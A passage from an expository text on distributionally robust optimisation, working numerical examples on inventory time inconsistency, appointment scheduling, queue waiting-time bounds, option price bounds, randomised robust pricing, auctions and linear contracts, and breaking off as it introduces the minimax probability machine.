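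Suppose the original seller pays 1 for each unit left at the end of a period and 4 for each unit of demand left waiting. If we ignore discounting, the purchase price does not affect the best level, because the seller eventually buys one unit for each unit demanded. The critical ratio is then 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8, and Scarf's formula gives a level of 122.5 units. The worst case is the rush distribution, with demands of 85 and 160, each 37.5 units from that level. The expected cost per period is 0.8 × 37.5 × 1 + 0.2 × 37.5 × 4 = 60.

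### Plans that stop being robust

The seller in this example can follow the same rule forever. In other problems, a plan that is robust at the start is no longer robust once the seller has seen some demand. Economists call this *time inconsistency*. *Time (in)consistency of multistage distributionally robust inventory models with moment constraints* (Xin and Goldberg, 2013) gives a two-period example.

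A seller starts with 10 units and can order more at no cost. First-period demand is between 1 and 3, with mean 2 and standard deviation 1, so it must be 1 or 3 with equal probability. Each unit left over after the first period costs 2, so the expected cost for that period is 16 if the seller orders nothing at the start. Second-period demand is independent of the first, cannot be negative, and has mean 8 and standard deviation 2. In that period, each unit left over or short costs 1.

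The seller enters the second period with 9 or 7 units. If only 7 are left, should the seller order one more?

| Plan when 7 units are left | Worst-case total cost, judged at the start | Worst-case total cost, judged again after the first demand |
|---|---|---|
| Order nothing | 18.00 | 18.24 |
| Order one unit | 18.06 | 18.12 |

At the start, the best plan is to order nothing. The adversary must choose one distribution for second-period demand without knowing whether the stock will be 9 or 7. High demand is worse for a seller with 7 units and low demand is worse for one with 9, so the two cases partly hedge each other. Raiffa's coin toss created a similar hedge. After the first period the seller knows the stock, so this hedge no longer exists. With 7 units, the worst-case cost of the second period is √5 ≈ 2.24, and ordering one more unit reduces it to 2. A seller who recalculates will therefore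 abandon the original plan.

This cannot happen if the robust stock level never falls from one period to the next and the seller starts at or below the first level. The seller can then reach the desired stock whatever demand has been. Xin and Goldberg credit Jagannathan with an earlier version of this condition, which holds whenever costs and moments stay the same over time. The condition fails in the example because the seller can be stuck with 9 units when 8 would be best.

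Consistency also depends on what the seller knows. If the seller knows only the mean and range, some optimal plan is always consistent, because the worst-case distribution is the same for every stock level and the adversary gains nothing from seeing the stock. The same reasoning applies if the seller also knows the mean absolute deviation.

Even when a consistent plan exists, other plans with the same worst-case cost at the start may be inconsistent. In a second example, the robust level for the second period is 10 units. A plan that orders up to 9.9 after one first-period demand and 10.1 after the other has the same worst-case cost at the start as a plan that always orders up to 10, but a seller who recalculates will always choose 10. In a third example, the two calculations recommend the same plan but give worst-case costs of 5 and 5.10.

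#### Rectangular sets

One remedy is to let the adversary respond to past demand from the beginning. Xin and Goldberg describe a *rectangular* set that contains every joint distribution for which

$$\mathbb{E}[D_t\mid D_1,\dots,D_{t-1}]=\mu_t,\qquad \mathbb{E}[D_t^2\mid D_1,\dots,D_{t-1}]=\mu_t^2+\sigma_t^2.$$

Here Dₜ is demand in period t. Its mean and variance are the same after every history, but the rest of its distribution may change. The seller can now work backwards from the last period, solving one moment problem for each possible stock level. This method, dynamic programming, yields a plan that the seller has no reason to change later.

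In the two-period example, the seller's plan is to order one unit when 7 are left. When 9 units are left, the worst-case demand is 6.8 with probability 0.72 and 11.2 otherwise. When the seller has topped up to 8, it is 6 or 10 with equal probability. The rectangular set raises the worst-case cost from 18 to 18.12 because it allows the second demand to depend on the first. A seller who is sure that the demands are independent, and can commit to a plan, may prefer the original set.

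#### Demand that carries over

The latest demand is often the best forecast of the next. Demand is a *martingale* if its expected next value always equals its current value. *Distributionally robust inventory control when demand is a martingale* (Xin and Goldberg, 2015) finds the robust policy for such demand when the seller knows its mean and range, using a rectangular ambiguity set.

Suppose demand has a mean of 100 and a range of 0 to 200, the seller starts with no stock, and each unit left over or short costs 1 per period. If demand is independent over two periods, the worst case is an equal chance of 0 and 200 in each, and the total expected cost is 200 whatever the seller orders. If demand is a martingale, the seller can stock 66.7 units and limit the worst-case expected cost to 133.3. When first-period demand is 0, it stays at 0, and the seller holds 66.7 units for two periods. When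 it is 200, the seller is 133.3 units short but then knows that second-period demand will also be 200.

In the general worst case, the product becomes obsolete at a random time, which is more believable than demand that jumps between its extremes every day. In the symmetric case, the worst-case cost under the martingale model approaches half of that under independence as the number of periods grows, but with other starting stocks the martingale model can cost more. In simulations where demand followed a common forecasting model with this kind of dependence, the martingale policy did much better than the robust policy for independent demand. The simulations did not use sales records.

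### Appointments

A hospital must decide how much time to allow for each operation in a theatre. Let dᵢ be the duration of operation i and tᵢ the time allowed for it. The first surgeon starts on time, so W₁ = 0, and the later delays follow

$$W_{i+1}=\max(0,\;W_i+d_i-t_i).$$

The delay after the last operation is overtime. An overrun can delay every later surgeon, but time saved by finishing early is lost if the next surgeon has not yet arrived.

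Mak, Rong and Zhang (2015) solved the problem of minimising the worst-case expected cost of waiting and overtime when the planner knows only the mean μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ of each duration. *Distributionally Robust Selection of the Best* (2019) summarises their result. For a given sequence of operations, the problem becomes a second-order cone programme, and the best allowance has the form

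$$t_i=\mu_i+\eta_i\sigma_i,$$

where the number ηᵢ depends on the operation's place in the sequence and on the moments of all the operations. The best sequence puts the operations in order of increasing variance.

#### Why the problem is tractable

In an example with two operations, each minute of waiting costs 1 and each minute of overtime costs 0.5. The variable yᵢ is the cost of one extra minute in operation i. Then y₂ is 0.5 if the day ends late and 0 otherwise, while y₁ is 0 if there is slack after the first operation, 1 if only the second surgeon waits, and 1.5 if the delay lasts until the end of the day. The total cost is the largest of four linear functions of the durations, one for each possible pair (y₁, y₂).

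Now let the durations depend on each other in any way, and suppose the adversary has chosen a probability for each pair. A covariance is never larger than the product of the two standard deviations, so the expected cost is at most

$$\sum_i\Big\{(\mu_i-t_i)\,\mathbb{E}[y_i]+\sigma_i\,\mathrm{sd}(y_i)\Big\}.$$

The adversary can attain this by making each duration a linear function of yᵢ. The search over distributions then becomes a search over a few probabilities, with cone constraints that come from the standard deviations. Ten operations have 1,024 combinations of delays, but the planner needs only 66 probabilities, one for each unbroken run of delays.

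Suppose two operations each last 60 minutes on average, with standard deviations of 10 and 20 minutes, and the session lasts 120 minutes. If the less variable operation goes first, it should get 66.8 minutes and the other 53.2.

| First operation (minutes) | Second operation (minutes) | Probability | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54.7 | 32.1 | 0.34 | 0 |
| 54.7 | 74.4 | 0.44 | 10.6 |
| 78.8 | 74.4 | 0.22 | 28.7 |

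The expected cost is about 11. When the more variable operation goes first, the worst-case cost under the best allowances is 15.3, because its overruns can delay both the other surgeon and the end of the day.

Knowing some of the correlations between durations would rule out some of these cases. *Exploiting Partial Correlations in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2018) shows that the exact problem can still be solved in polynomial time with this information.

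#### Results on hospital data

*Distributionally Robust Selection of the Best* tests methods for sequencing four caesarean sections, using durations recorded in 2014 at a large hospital in Anhui Province, China. Each method used a random 20%, 50% or 80% of each obstetrician's records, and the full records served as the true distribution. All methods set the time allowances with Mak, Rong and Zhang's formula, so the test compares only the sequences.

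In five of the six settings, ordering by estimated variance led to lower costs than relying on the best-fitting distribution or on the sample itself. The exception was the larger data set with 80% of the records available. Costs were lower still with another robust method, which fitted six families of distributions to the records, kept those that passed a statistical test, and chose the sequence with the lowest worst-case cost over those that remained. At some of the higher cost quantiles, ordering by variance cost over 10% more than this method. The paper attributes the gap to errors in the estimated moments and to the information that two moments leave out. The tests used real durations, but no hospital used the schedules.

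More records would not remove the second problem, so *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Appointment Scheduling over Wasserstein Balls* (2019) replaces moment sets with Wasserstein sets.

Other recent work uses no probabilities. *Robust Appointment Scheduling with Waiting Time Guarantees* (2024) uses only ranges for service times, allows for no-shows, and limits each customer's wait. On data from a university hospital's radiology department, its method kept waits acceptable and in some cases lowered the cost of idle time and overtime compared with existing robust methods. *Robust Appointment Scheduling with Heterogeneous Costs* (2026) also plans for the worst-case durations, and derives properties that every optimal schedule has. Planning with ranges alone discards useful information when a clinic can reliably estimate averages.

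### Queues

In a queue the manager does not choose when customers arrive. Let Vₙ be the service time of customer n and Uₙ the gap until the next arrival. With a single server, waiting times follow the same recursion as before:

$$W_{n+1}=\max(0,\;W_n+V_n-U_n).$$

We assume that the service times V and the gaps U between arrivals are all independent, and we define X = V − U. The mean of X must be negative, or the queue will grow without limit.

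John Kingman found the best-known bound on the average wait in 1962. Its proof needs only means and variances. Let I be the time the server stands idle between two customers, so that W′ − I = W + X, where W′ is the next customer's wait. At least one of W′ and I is always zero. In the long run W′ and W have the same distribution, so taking expected values gives 𝔼[I] = −𝔼[X]. Squaring both sides first and then taking expected values gives

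$$\mathbb{E}[W]=\frac{\mathbb{E}[X^2]-\mathbb{E}[I^2]}{-2\,\mathbb{E}[X]}\ \le\ \frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{-2\,\mathbb{E}[X]},$$

because 𝔼[I²] is at least 𝔼[I]² = 𝔼[X]².

Suppose customers arrive every 10 minutes on average and service takes 8 minutes on average, with standard deviations equal to the means. The average wait is then at most (100 + 64)/(2 × 2) = 41 minutes. If both times follow exponential distributions, which match these means and standard deviations, the average wait is 32 minutes.

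Some distributions of X come arbitrarily close to Kingman's bound by combining ordinary steps with a very rare and very long delay. But knowing the means and variances of V and U separately gives a manager more information, and finding the sharpest bound for that case is a famous problem. Researchers have long conjectured that the worst service times and gaps each take only two values. *Second-order bounds for the M/M/s queue with random arrival rate* (2023) described the conjecture as still open.

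#### The mean absolute deviation again

van Eekelen, den Hertog and van Leeuwaarden (2019), in *MAD dispersion measure makes extremal queue analysis simple*, avoid the difficulty by replacing the variance with the mean absolute deviation. Each wait is a convex function of all earlier service times and gaps, which are independent. The usual three-point distributions are therefore worst for every customer's average wait, and for the mean and variance of the long-run wait. With a known variance, the worst values of one service time would depend on all the others.

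The calculation is also manageable if the facts concern X directly. A formula that Frank Spitzer published in 1956 expresses the average wait through sums of steps, so the order of the steps does not matter. For 20 steps, this reduces the number of terms from 3.5 billion to 1,770.

In one example, the average gap between arrivals is 1, with a mean absolute deviation of 1, and service times have a mean absolute deviation of 0.1. Gaps and service times both range from 0 to 10. When the average service time is 0.5, in the worst case half the customers arrive at the same time as the previous one, and about one in 190 needs a service time of 10. The next table gives upper bounds on the average wait. Kingman's bound uses the variances of the three-point distributions, which are the largest possible given these means, mean absolute deviations and ranges.

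| Average service time | Bound from range, mean and mean absolute deviation | Kingman's bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 5.5 |
| 0.9 | 24.3 | 27.5 |
| 0.99 | 271.8 | 275.0 |

The bounds use different information, so the table does not show that one measure of spread is better than the other. Van Eekelen and colleagues warn that their bound depends heavily on the range. A distribution with a given mean absolute deviation can still have very large values if they are rare enough, so the bound on the long-run wait grows without limit as the range widens.

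The suggested range is the mean of X plus or minus k mean absolute deviations. For exponential interarrival and service times and a server who is busy 80% of the time, the true average wait is 3.2 times the average gap between arrivals. In the same units, the bound is 3.5 for k = 2 and 5.2 for k = 3. For k = 1.5 it is 2.6, below the true value, because the range leaves out long delays that do occur.

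Accurate bounds for busy queues also require more data. In simulations with uniformly distributed times, the average error in the upper bound with 150 observations was 15% at a load of 50% and 33% at a load of 90%. With 10,000 observations, the errors fell to 2% and 6%. All these tests used simulated queues, so they don't show whether the bounds would help a manager staff a real queue better.

### Option prices

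A European call option gives its holder the right to buy a share at a fixed price K, the *strike*, on a fixed date. If the share is then worth S, the option pays max(S − K, 0). This has the same form as unmet demand, with the share price as demand and the strike as the order. Andrew Lo used this in 1987 to bound the option's value when only the mean and standard deviation of the final share price are known. *On some semi-parametric estimates for European option prices* (2023) notes that Lo's bound follows from Scarf's.

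With a strike of 120, a mean of 100, a standard deviation of 30 and no interest, the bound is (√(30² + 20²) − 20)/2 = 8.03. In the worst case, the share ends at 156.1 with probability 0.22 and at 83.9 otherwise. Under a normal distribution, the option is worth 4.53. As with demand, ruling out negative values changes the bound only for strikes below 54.5.

The two moments give no useful lower bound on the option's price here. If the share ends at 120 with probability 0.69 and at 55 otherwise, the mean and standard deviation match the given values and the option is worth nothing.

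Option pricing uses *risk-neutral* probabilities, which make expected payoffs equal market prices. Without interest or dividends, the mean of the future share price under these probabilities is today's share price, which traders can observe. They can't directly observe the variance, which may differ from the variance of past prices. An error in the variance makes the bound wrong.

#### Using the prices of other options

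The prices of traded options avoid this problem. Each is the expected value of a known function of the final share price, so it serves as a moment. Bertsimas and Popescu developed this approach in 2002, in work that Kuhn and colleagues count among the beginnings of modern distributionally robust optimisation. *Revisiting semidefinite programming approaches to options pricing* (2021) sets out the general problem of finding the largest and smallest expected payoff over all distributions that match the observed prices and any known means or covariances.

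Suppose the share costs 100 and calls on it trade at the following prices.

| Strike | Price |
|---|---|
| 110 | 7.60 |
| 130 | 2.50 |
| 150 | 0.60 |

For the upper bound on a call with strike 120, the majorant is half a call with strike 110 plus half a call with strike 130. It always pays at least as much as the option and costs 3.80 + 1.25 = 5.05. For the lower bound, buying one and a half calls with strike 130 and selling half a call with strike 150 never pays more than the option and costs 3.75 − 0.30 = 3.45. For each bound, some distribution matches the observed prices and attains it, so no other combination of these calls, the share and cash can narrow the range.

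The range from 3.45 to 5.05 is much narrower than the range from 0 to 8.03, and traders can enforce it. If the option sold for 6, a trader could sell it, buy the two half calls for 5.05 and keep the difference, less trading costs, without risk. A bound based on an estimated variance does not allow such a trade. For options on several shares, the search covers joint distributions and becomes much harder, so the 2021 paper uses semidefinite programming.

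#### Comparisons with market data and standard models

*Improved Semi-Parametric Bounds for Tail Probability and Expected Loss* (2024) compares methods on NAB Ltd. call options with several expiry dates. Lo's bound tended to overprice the options, as an upper bound should, but this makes it a poor estimate of the price. The normal assumption underpriced them significantly, which shows the risk of relying on it.

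Assumptions about the distribution's shape can tighten the bound. *Computing semiparametric bounds on the expected payments of insurance instruments* (2016) restricts the distribution of the final price to single-peaked mixtures of lognormals. The resulting bound is close to Lo's when the components are very narrow, and falls to the Black–Scholes price, the standard price under a single lognormal distribution, as they widen. The same calculation applies to an insurer that pays only the part of a loss above a deductible, with the deductible in place of the strike.

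## Prices, auctions and contracts

A seller of a new product has to set a price without knowing what buyers will pay. Suppose the seller has one item, which costs nothing to supply, and faces one buyer. The buyer's value, meaning the most the buyer would pay, has a known mean μ and lies between 0 and a known limit b. The seller wants the highest guaranteed expected revenue.

A seller who asks for slightly more than the buyer's value loses the whole sale, whereas a newsvendor who orders slightly too much loses only a little. Because of this sudden loss of revenue, the seller can raise the worst-case expected revenue by drawing the price at random. Randomising the order quantity would not help the newsvendor.

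### The best fixed price

At a price p below μ, the adversary wants the buyer to refuse as often as possible, so it puts as much probability as it can just below p. The rest must be on high values to keep the mean at μ, and b is the most effective choice. The probability of a sale is then

$$\frac{\mu-p}{b-p}.$$

Duality confirms that expected revenue can't be lower. The proof requires a line that lies on or below the revenue at every value v, which becomes a majorant of the loss when the signs are reversed. The line p(v − p)/(b − p) qualifies because revenue is 0 for values up to p and p for higher values. Its expected value is p times the probability given above. A price of μ or more guarantees no revenue, because the value could always be at or below the price.

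The guarantee is therefore p(μ − p)/(b − p). Setting its derivative to zero gives the best fixed price,

$$p^*=b-\sqrt{b(b-\mu)},$$

with a guarantee of p*²/b. If the mean is 0.5 and the limit is 1, the seller charges 0.293 and guarantees 0.086. In the worst case, only 29% of buyers accept a price that is well below the average value.

### Drawing the price at random

A seller can guarantee more expected revenue by tossing a coin to choose between two prices than by setting the best fixed price. In an example from *Selling to the mean* (Kos and Messner, 2015), the buyer's value has a mean of 0.75 and an upper limit of 1, so the best fixed price is 1/2 and the guarantee is 0.25. If the seller tosses a coin to choose between 1/3 and 1/2, the guarantee rises to 0.26. A buyer whose value is just below 1/2 now buys half the time instead of never.

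The best random price has a density proportional to 1/p on an interval from L to b:

$$h(p)=\frac{1}{p\,\ln(b/L)}.$$

A buyer with value v above L accepts every price below v, and so pays on average

$$\int_L^v p\,h(p)\,dp=\frac{v-L}{\ln(b/L)}.$$

The density was chosen to make this a straight line in v. Buyers with values below L pay nothing, and the line is negative there, so it never lies above the revenue. Whatever the distribution, the seller therefore earns at least (μ − L)/ln(b/L) on average. This is largest when

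$$L\,\big(1+\ln(b/L)\big)=\mu,$$

and the guarantee then equals L itself. With a mean of 0.5 and a limit of 1, L is about 0.187, more than double the guarantee of the best fixed price.

No selling rule guarantees more than L, because the ambiguity set contains a distribution that limits expected revenue to L even if the seller knows it. Under this distribution, the buyer accepts a price p with probability L/p, for every p from L to b. The buyer's value therefore equals b with probability L/b and is otherwise spread over the rest of the interval. Economists call this the equal-revenue distribution, because every price in the interval earns p × L/p = L. Its mean is L(1 + ln(b/L)), which equals μ, so it belongs to the ambiguity set.

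If the seller uses the random price, any distribution on the interval with mean μ is a worst case, including many with only two points. The adversary needs the whole equal-revenue curve only to ensure that the seller can't earn more by choosing another price.

The seller can also let the buyer choose from a menu of lotteries. *Screening with Limited Information* (Chen, Hu and Wang, 2021) gives an example in which the buyer's value is 0, 1/2 or 1 and has a mean of 1/2. The seller charges 2/3 for the item, or 1/3 for a 2/3 chance of getting it. A buyer with value 1/2 takes the lottery and a buyer with value 1 buys the item outright, assuming that indifferent buyers choose the option that earns the seller more. Each buyer then pays two thirds of their value, so average revenue is 1/3 under every such distribution, while the best fixed price guarantees only 1/4.

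### Why randomising helps, and when it cannot

Under a fixed price, the line has to pass below the jump at p, so it falls well short of the revenue from buyers with values just above p. With a random price, the line only has to stay below the average revenue over all the draws. It can lie closer to that average because low prices bring in revenue from buyers who would not buy at higher ones.

Randomising the decision cannot help if the loss is convex in the decision and averages of allowed decisions are also allowed. As with the newsvendor's order, the average decision does at least as well as the random one, so any majorant for the random decision also works for the average. Guan and Mišić (2023), in *Randomized Robust Price Optimization*, prove this for pricing when every possible revenue function is concave in the price, as when demand falls linearly. Revenue from a single buyer is not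 concave, since it rises with the price and then drops to zero.

According to Guan and Mišić, randomising is useless in only a small class of pricing problems. *“Dice”-sion–Making Under Uncertainty* shows more generally that, for any ambiguity-averse risk measure that meets a mild continuity condition, there is a decision problem in which a random decision does strictly better than every fixed one.

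Chen and colleagues measure the gain from randomising exactly for convex ambiguity sets. By the minimax theorem, the best random rule guarantees as much as the seller would earn if the adversary chose the distribution first and the seller then responded. Against a known distribution, a fixed price is best, as Myerson and then Riley and Zeckhauser showed in the early 1980s. The gain from randomising, here 0.187 − 0.086 = 0.101, therefore equals the increase in a fixed-price seller's worst-case revenue from learning the distribution before setting the price.

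A fixed price is enough if one distribution in the set is the worst for every price. This holds in Bergemann and Schlag's 2011 paper on robust monopoly pricing, where the seller's estimated distribution may be slightly wrong. The adversary's best response is a distribution that lowers the probability of a sale at every price as far as the set allows. A fixed price is also enough if only one price is best under the worst-case distribution. Chen and colleagues give the example of a market with several customer groups whose shares are unknown, where each group's probability of buying is a known concave function of the price.

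#### What the seller must be able to do

Randomising the price works only if the adversary cannot see the draw before choosing the distribution. If it could, the random price above would guarantee only 0.042, half as much as the best fixed price. For a real seller, this means buyers' values must not depend on the price drawn.

The seller must also charge whatever price is drawn. About 41% of the draws are above the mean of 0.5, and such a price guarantees nothing by itself. A seller who recalculated after the draw would go back to 0.293, much as sellers abandon the inventory plans in the previous section halfway through.

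Guan and Mišić suggest varying prices over time or between places. If three price lists have probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, a shop could use them for 4, 6 and 10 weeks out of 20, and online shops already show different prices to different customers in experiments. Customers who can wait for a cheap week would weaken the guarantee. In tests based on grocery sales, randomising raised worst-case revenue by up to 92%. On new data, randomised prices earned more than prices that ignored uncertainty. They also earned more than fixed robust prices under one demand model, and about the same under another. The tests bounded the demand model's parameters instead of using moments.

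For a single buyer, randomising adds at most 0.1331b to the guarantee. *An Optimal Distributionally Robust Auction* (2020) concludes that a seller should use a rule without randomness if the random one would cost more than that to run.

### The upper limit and the variance

Kos and Messner show that knowing only the mean guarantees the seller nothing. Without an upper limit on the buyer's value, the adversary can make that value almost always 0 and very rarely enormous, so a sale almost never happens. A more accurate estimate of the mean does not help. With a limit, the guarantee is positive, but it falls as the limit rises. The next table keeps the mean at 0.5.

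| Upper limit b | Guarantee, best fixed price | Guarantee, best random price |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.086 | 0.187 |
| 10 | 0.0064 | 0.087 |
| 100 | 0.0006 | 0.059 |

A seller can rarely be sure of the upper limit, and the random price is far less sensitive to it than a fixed price. This lower sensitivity may be a better argument for randomising than the gain at any one limit.

A known variance can replace the upper limit. *Robust Optimality of Bundling Goods Beyond Finite Variance* (2025) credits Azar and Micali (2012) with the first worst-case analysis of pricing for this case. For a fixed price p below the mean, Cantelli's inequality shows that the item sells with probability at least

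$$\frac{(\mu-p)^2}{(\mu-p)^2+\sigma^2}.$$

If the buyer's value has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 30, the best fixed price is 59 and guarantees 38.4.

For random prices, Kos and Messner find that the best density has the form a/p + c, with c negative, on an interval from L to U. The expected payment is then a quadratic function of the value on that interval, just as Scarf's majorant was a parabola. The equal-revenue distribution is again the worst case, and its mean and variance determine the interval:

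$$L\big(1+\ln(U/L)\big)=\mu,\qquad L(2U-L)=\mu^2+\sigma^2.$$

With the same figures, the seller draws a price between 52.1 and 130.7 and guarantees 52.1.

*Optimal selling mechanisms under moment conditions* (Carrasco, Farinha Luz and colleagues, 2018) extends this to any number N of known moments. The buyer's payment follows a polynomial of degree N in the buyer's value, adjusted so that it is never negative and never falls as the value rises. To find a selling rule, the seller therefore only has to find N coefficients. These guarantees are amounts of money, not shares of an informed seller's revenue. Cristi and colleagues proved that without an upper limit on the buyer's value, even knowing all the moments guarantees no fixed share.

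### Auctions

When there are several bidders, their bids help set the price. In a *second-price auction*, the highest bidder wins and pays the larger of the second-highest bid and the seller's minimum price, called the reserve. Bidders do best to bid their true values, so the seller only has to choose the reserve.

Che (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Optimal Auction Design under Mean Constraints*, assumes that the seller knows each bidder's mean and the range of values, but not how the values depend on each other. Suppose there are n bidders with the same mean. In the worst case, one bidder chosen at random has a value from the equal-revenue distribution that starts at some number α, and every other bidder's value is exactly α. No reserve can then earn more than α. The known mean determines α:

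$$\alpha\Big(1+\frac1n\ln(b/\alpha)\Big)=\mu.$$

For n = 1, this is the earlier equation for L. With a mean of 0.5 and a limit of 1, the guarantee is 0.317 with two bidders and 0.464 with ten, and it approaches 0.5 as more bidders join.

The seller attains this guarantee by setting no reserve with probability (n − 1)/(n − 1 + ln(b/α)), and otherwise drawing a reserve r between α and b with density proportional to 1/r. The seller sets no reserve 47% of the time with two bidders and 92% of the time with ten. If the means differ, a bidder with a very low mean may not affect the result. For example, with means of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1, the seller can ignore the third bidder and guarantees 0.366.

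Che proves that this auction is the best among rules that never give the item to a bidder who is certain to be outbid, a class that includes all the standard auctions. Che also shows that it is not always the best among all possible rules.

#### How the assumptions change the answer

Koçyiğit and co-authors consider an adversary who knows the reserve price before choosing the distribution. According to Che, they also propose a lottery that only the highest bidder can win. Under the worst-case distribution, this lottery has the same outcome as Che's random reserve.

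In *Distributionally Robust Pricing in Independent Private Value Auctions*, Suzdaltsev (2020) assumes that the bidders' values are independent draws from one distribution and that the reserve price is fixed. With two or more bidders, a reserve equal to the seller's own cost is an optimal choice, but a seller facing a single buyer should charge more than cost. In *An Optimal Distributionally Robust Auction*, Suzdaltsev lets the values be correlated and looks for the best deterministic rule. That rule gives the item to the bidder with the highest score, where each bidder's score is a linear function of their bid.

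Bachrach and Talgam-Cohen (2022), in *Distributional Robustness*, keep the bidders' values independent but allow random rules. With two bidders, a second-price auction with a random reserve is the best of all rules, and the worst-case distribution is the same equal-revenue distribution as for a single buyer. With three or more bidders, they find the best random reserve for a second-price auction, but some other rule may do better.

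The next table compares the guarantees when each bidder's mean is 0.5 and the limit is 1.

| Bidders | Best fixed price or reserve | Best random price or reserve |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.086 | 0.187 |
| Two, values may depend on each other in any way | 0.172 | 0.317 |
| Two, independent values from one distribution | 0.250 | 0.339 |

Independence between bidders is worth 0.078 to a seller with a fixed reserve price but only 0.022 to one who randomises the reserve. If a random reserve is practical, a seller who is unsure whether bidders influence each other therefore loses little by allowing for any dependence.

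#### Several goods

Carroll showed in 2017 that a seller with several products gets the best guarantee by pricing them separately rather than in bundles, if the seller knows the distribution of the buyer's value for each product but not how these values depend on each other. Chen and colleagues point out that when this dependence is unknown, the seller can treat each product as a single-product problem, even if its own distribution is ambiguous. *Robustly Optimal Mechanisms for Selling Multiple Goods* (Che and Zhong, 2023) shows that bundling some products can be the best choice if the known moments concern the values of groups of products.

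### Trade between two cautious parties

In the models so far, a cautious seller designs the rules. In Wolitzky's 2016 model of bilateral trade, the buyer and seller are both cautious. Each knows only the mean of the other's value and judges an offer by its worst case. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed in 1983 that, under standard conditions with known distributions, no voluntary rule can ensure trade whenever the buyer values the item more than the seller does, unless it is subsidised. Wolitzky finds exactly when cautious traders can achieve this without a subsidy.

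Suppose, for example, that both values lie between 0 and 1, with a mean of 0.4 for the buyer and 0.6 for the seller, and that the reference price is 0.5. Both report their values, and they trade if the buyer's is higher. The price is 0.5 if both can accept it, and otherwise the reported value of the one who cannot. A buyer with value 0.4 who reports it truthfully pays 0.4 in any trade and gains nothing. Reporting 0.3 might lower the price, but in the worst case the seller's value is always 0.6 and no trade takes place, so a cautious buyer has no reason to lie. The same argument applies to a seller with a value above 0.5.

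This honesty depends on people actually judging their reports by the worst case alone. For that buyer, reporting 0.3 is never worse than reporting 0.4 and is sometimes better, so anyone who gives any weight to favourable cases will underreport. Sellers in the earlier models, by contrast, can use the worst-case rule simply as a safety standard.

### Contracts with known expected output

An employer often knows roughly what a worker will produce on average, but not how output varies. Suppose output lies between 0 and 100. A worker who makes little effort produces 20 on average, and one who works hard produces 60 but bears a cost of 12. The employer cannot see effort, so pay depends on output. Pay cannot be negative.

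With a commission of 30%, the worker earns a net 18 − 12 = 6 by working hard and also 6 by taking it easy. If the worker chooses to work hard, the employer keeps 42. These figures depend only on the average outputs, so they hold for every distribution with those averages.

A bonus for reaching 50 has no such guarantee. A worker who takes it easy might produce 50 with probability 0.4 and nothing otherwise. Hard work might produce 100 with probability 0.2 and just under 50 otherwise, which still averages 60. The worker is then more likely to earn the bonus by taking it easy, and the employer gets at most 20 on average.

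Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen proved in 2019 that a linear contract, which pays a fixed share of output, always has the best guarantee when only the expected output of each action is known. Under the endpoint distributions, where output is either 0 or 100, the worker's expected pay from any contract is a fixed amount plus a constant share of expected output. The employer can drop the fixed amount without changing the worker's incentives, as long as the worker can always choose an action that costs nothing. So some linear contract does at least as well as any other against these distributions, and it gives the employer the same expected profit under every distribution with those averages.

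The theorem is one possible reason why commissions are common. But it applies only if the employer knows the average output of every action the worker could take, which may be harder to learn than how output varies under normal effort. Carroll's 2015 work on contracts deals with an employer who does not know all the available actions.

The employer may also be unsure about the worker's ability. In *Robust Mechanisms*, Carrasco, Farinha Luz and colleagues (2015) study a principal, such as an employer, who knows one moment of the distribution of the agent's private type. They allow payoffs that are not linear in what the contract assigns, and again treat the problem as a game against an adversary. The solution restricts how the principal's profit can vary with the agent's type.

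### Is the seller too pessimistic?

A critic could object that these rules protect against distributions no seller would expect. The next table gives the average revenue from three prices under four distributions with mean 0.5. A seller who believed values were spread evenly between 0 and 1 would charge 0.5.

| True distribution of the buyer's value | Price 0.5 | Price 0.293 | Random price |
|---|---|---|---|
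| Spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 0.250 | 0.207 | 0.197 |
| Equal-revenue | 0.187 | 0.187 | 0.187 |
| Just below 0.293, or 1 | 0.146 | 0.086 | 0.187 |
| Always 0.5, and the buyer refuses if indifferent | 0 | 0.293 | 0.187 |

The random price guarantees twice as much revenue as the best fixed price, but it earns less if values are spread evenly and much less if they are all close to the mean. It removes almost all the risk of not knowing the distribution, but also most of the chance of high revenue. A seller who can rule out values clustered just below 0.293 has little reason to randomise.

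One reply is that a guarantee does not depend on what the seller believes. Bachrach and Talgam-Cohen quote Carroll's 2019 survey of robust mechanism design, which describes a designer with partial information who "wishes to maximize a guarantee". On this view, the equal-revenue distribution is part of a proof that no higher guarantee is possible, so nobody has to find it plausible. This answers the objection that the seller is acting on a false belief, but a seller may still find the guarantee too expensive.

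Another reply is to give the adversary less power. Bachrach and Talgam-Cohen warn that a very strong adversary can lead to a trivial auction, and they take it as a good sign when the best rule is one that people already use. That test is somewhat circular, because a researcher who adjusts the assumptions until a familiar auction appears has learned little about why people use it. Che offers more independent evidence. Studies of timber, eBay and property auctions found reserves below the optimum in standard theory, and Che's rule also gives low reserves when there are many bidders. Sellers could have other reasons for setting low reserves, such as wanting to attract more bidders.

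Bergemann and Schlag (2008) instead minimise regret, which is the buyer's value minus the revenue. Their seller knows only that values lie between 0 and b, so no price guarantees any revenue. If the seller draws a price p between b/e and b with density 1/p, a buyer with value v above b/e pays v − b/e on average. Expected regret is therefore at most b/e, or about 0.37b, compared with 0.5b for the best fixed price. If b is 1 and the mean value is 0.5, this rule also guarantees expected revenue of 0.132, which is more than a seller who knows the mean can guarantee with any fixed price.

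The seller can also aim for a share of the best possible revenue. *Robust Revenue Maximization Under Minimal Statistical Information* (2019) describes a simple rule for a known mean μ and variance σ², which charges either μ/2 or μ + σ²/μ with equal probability. With a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 30, these prices are 50 and 109. The rule earns at least a quarter of the best possible revenue under every two-point distribution with those moments, but the share can be lower under other distributions. *From Optimization to Satisficing* (2026) applies satisficing to the same selling problem, so the seller tries to reach a target instead of maximising the worst case.

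## Classification and learning from moments

Moments can also help a seller predict each morning whether the day will be ordinary or a rush. A *classifier* assigns a label to each case based on its *features*, the measurements available in advance. Suppose the seller has two features, the number of orders received overnight and the number of visits to the seller's website.

### The minimax probability machine

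In *Minimax Probability Machine* (2001), Lanckriet, Bhattacharyya and colleagues looked for the best classifier when only the mean and covariance matrix of each class's features are known. These are μ₀ and Σ₀ for ordinary days, and μ₁ and Σ₁ for rush days. The classifier computes a score aᵀx from the features x and predicts a rush if the score reaches a threshold b.

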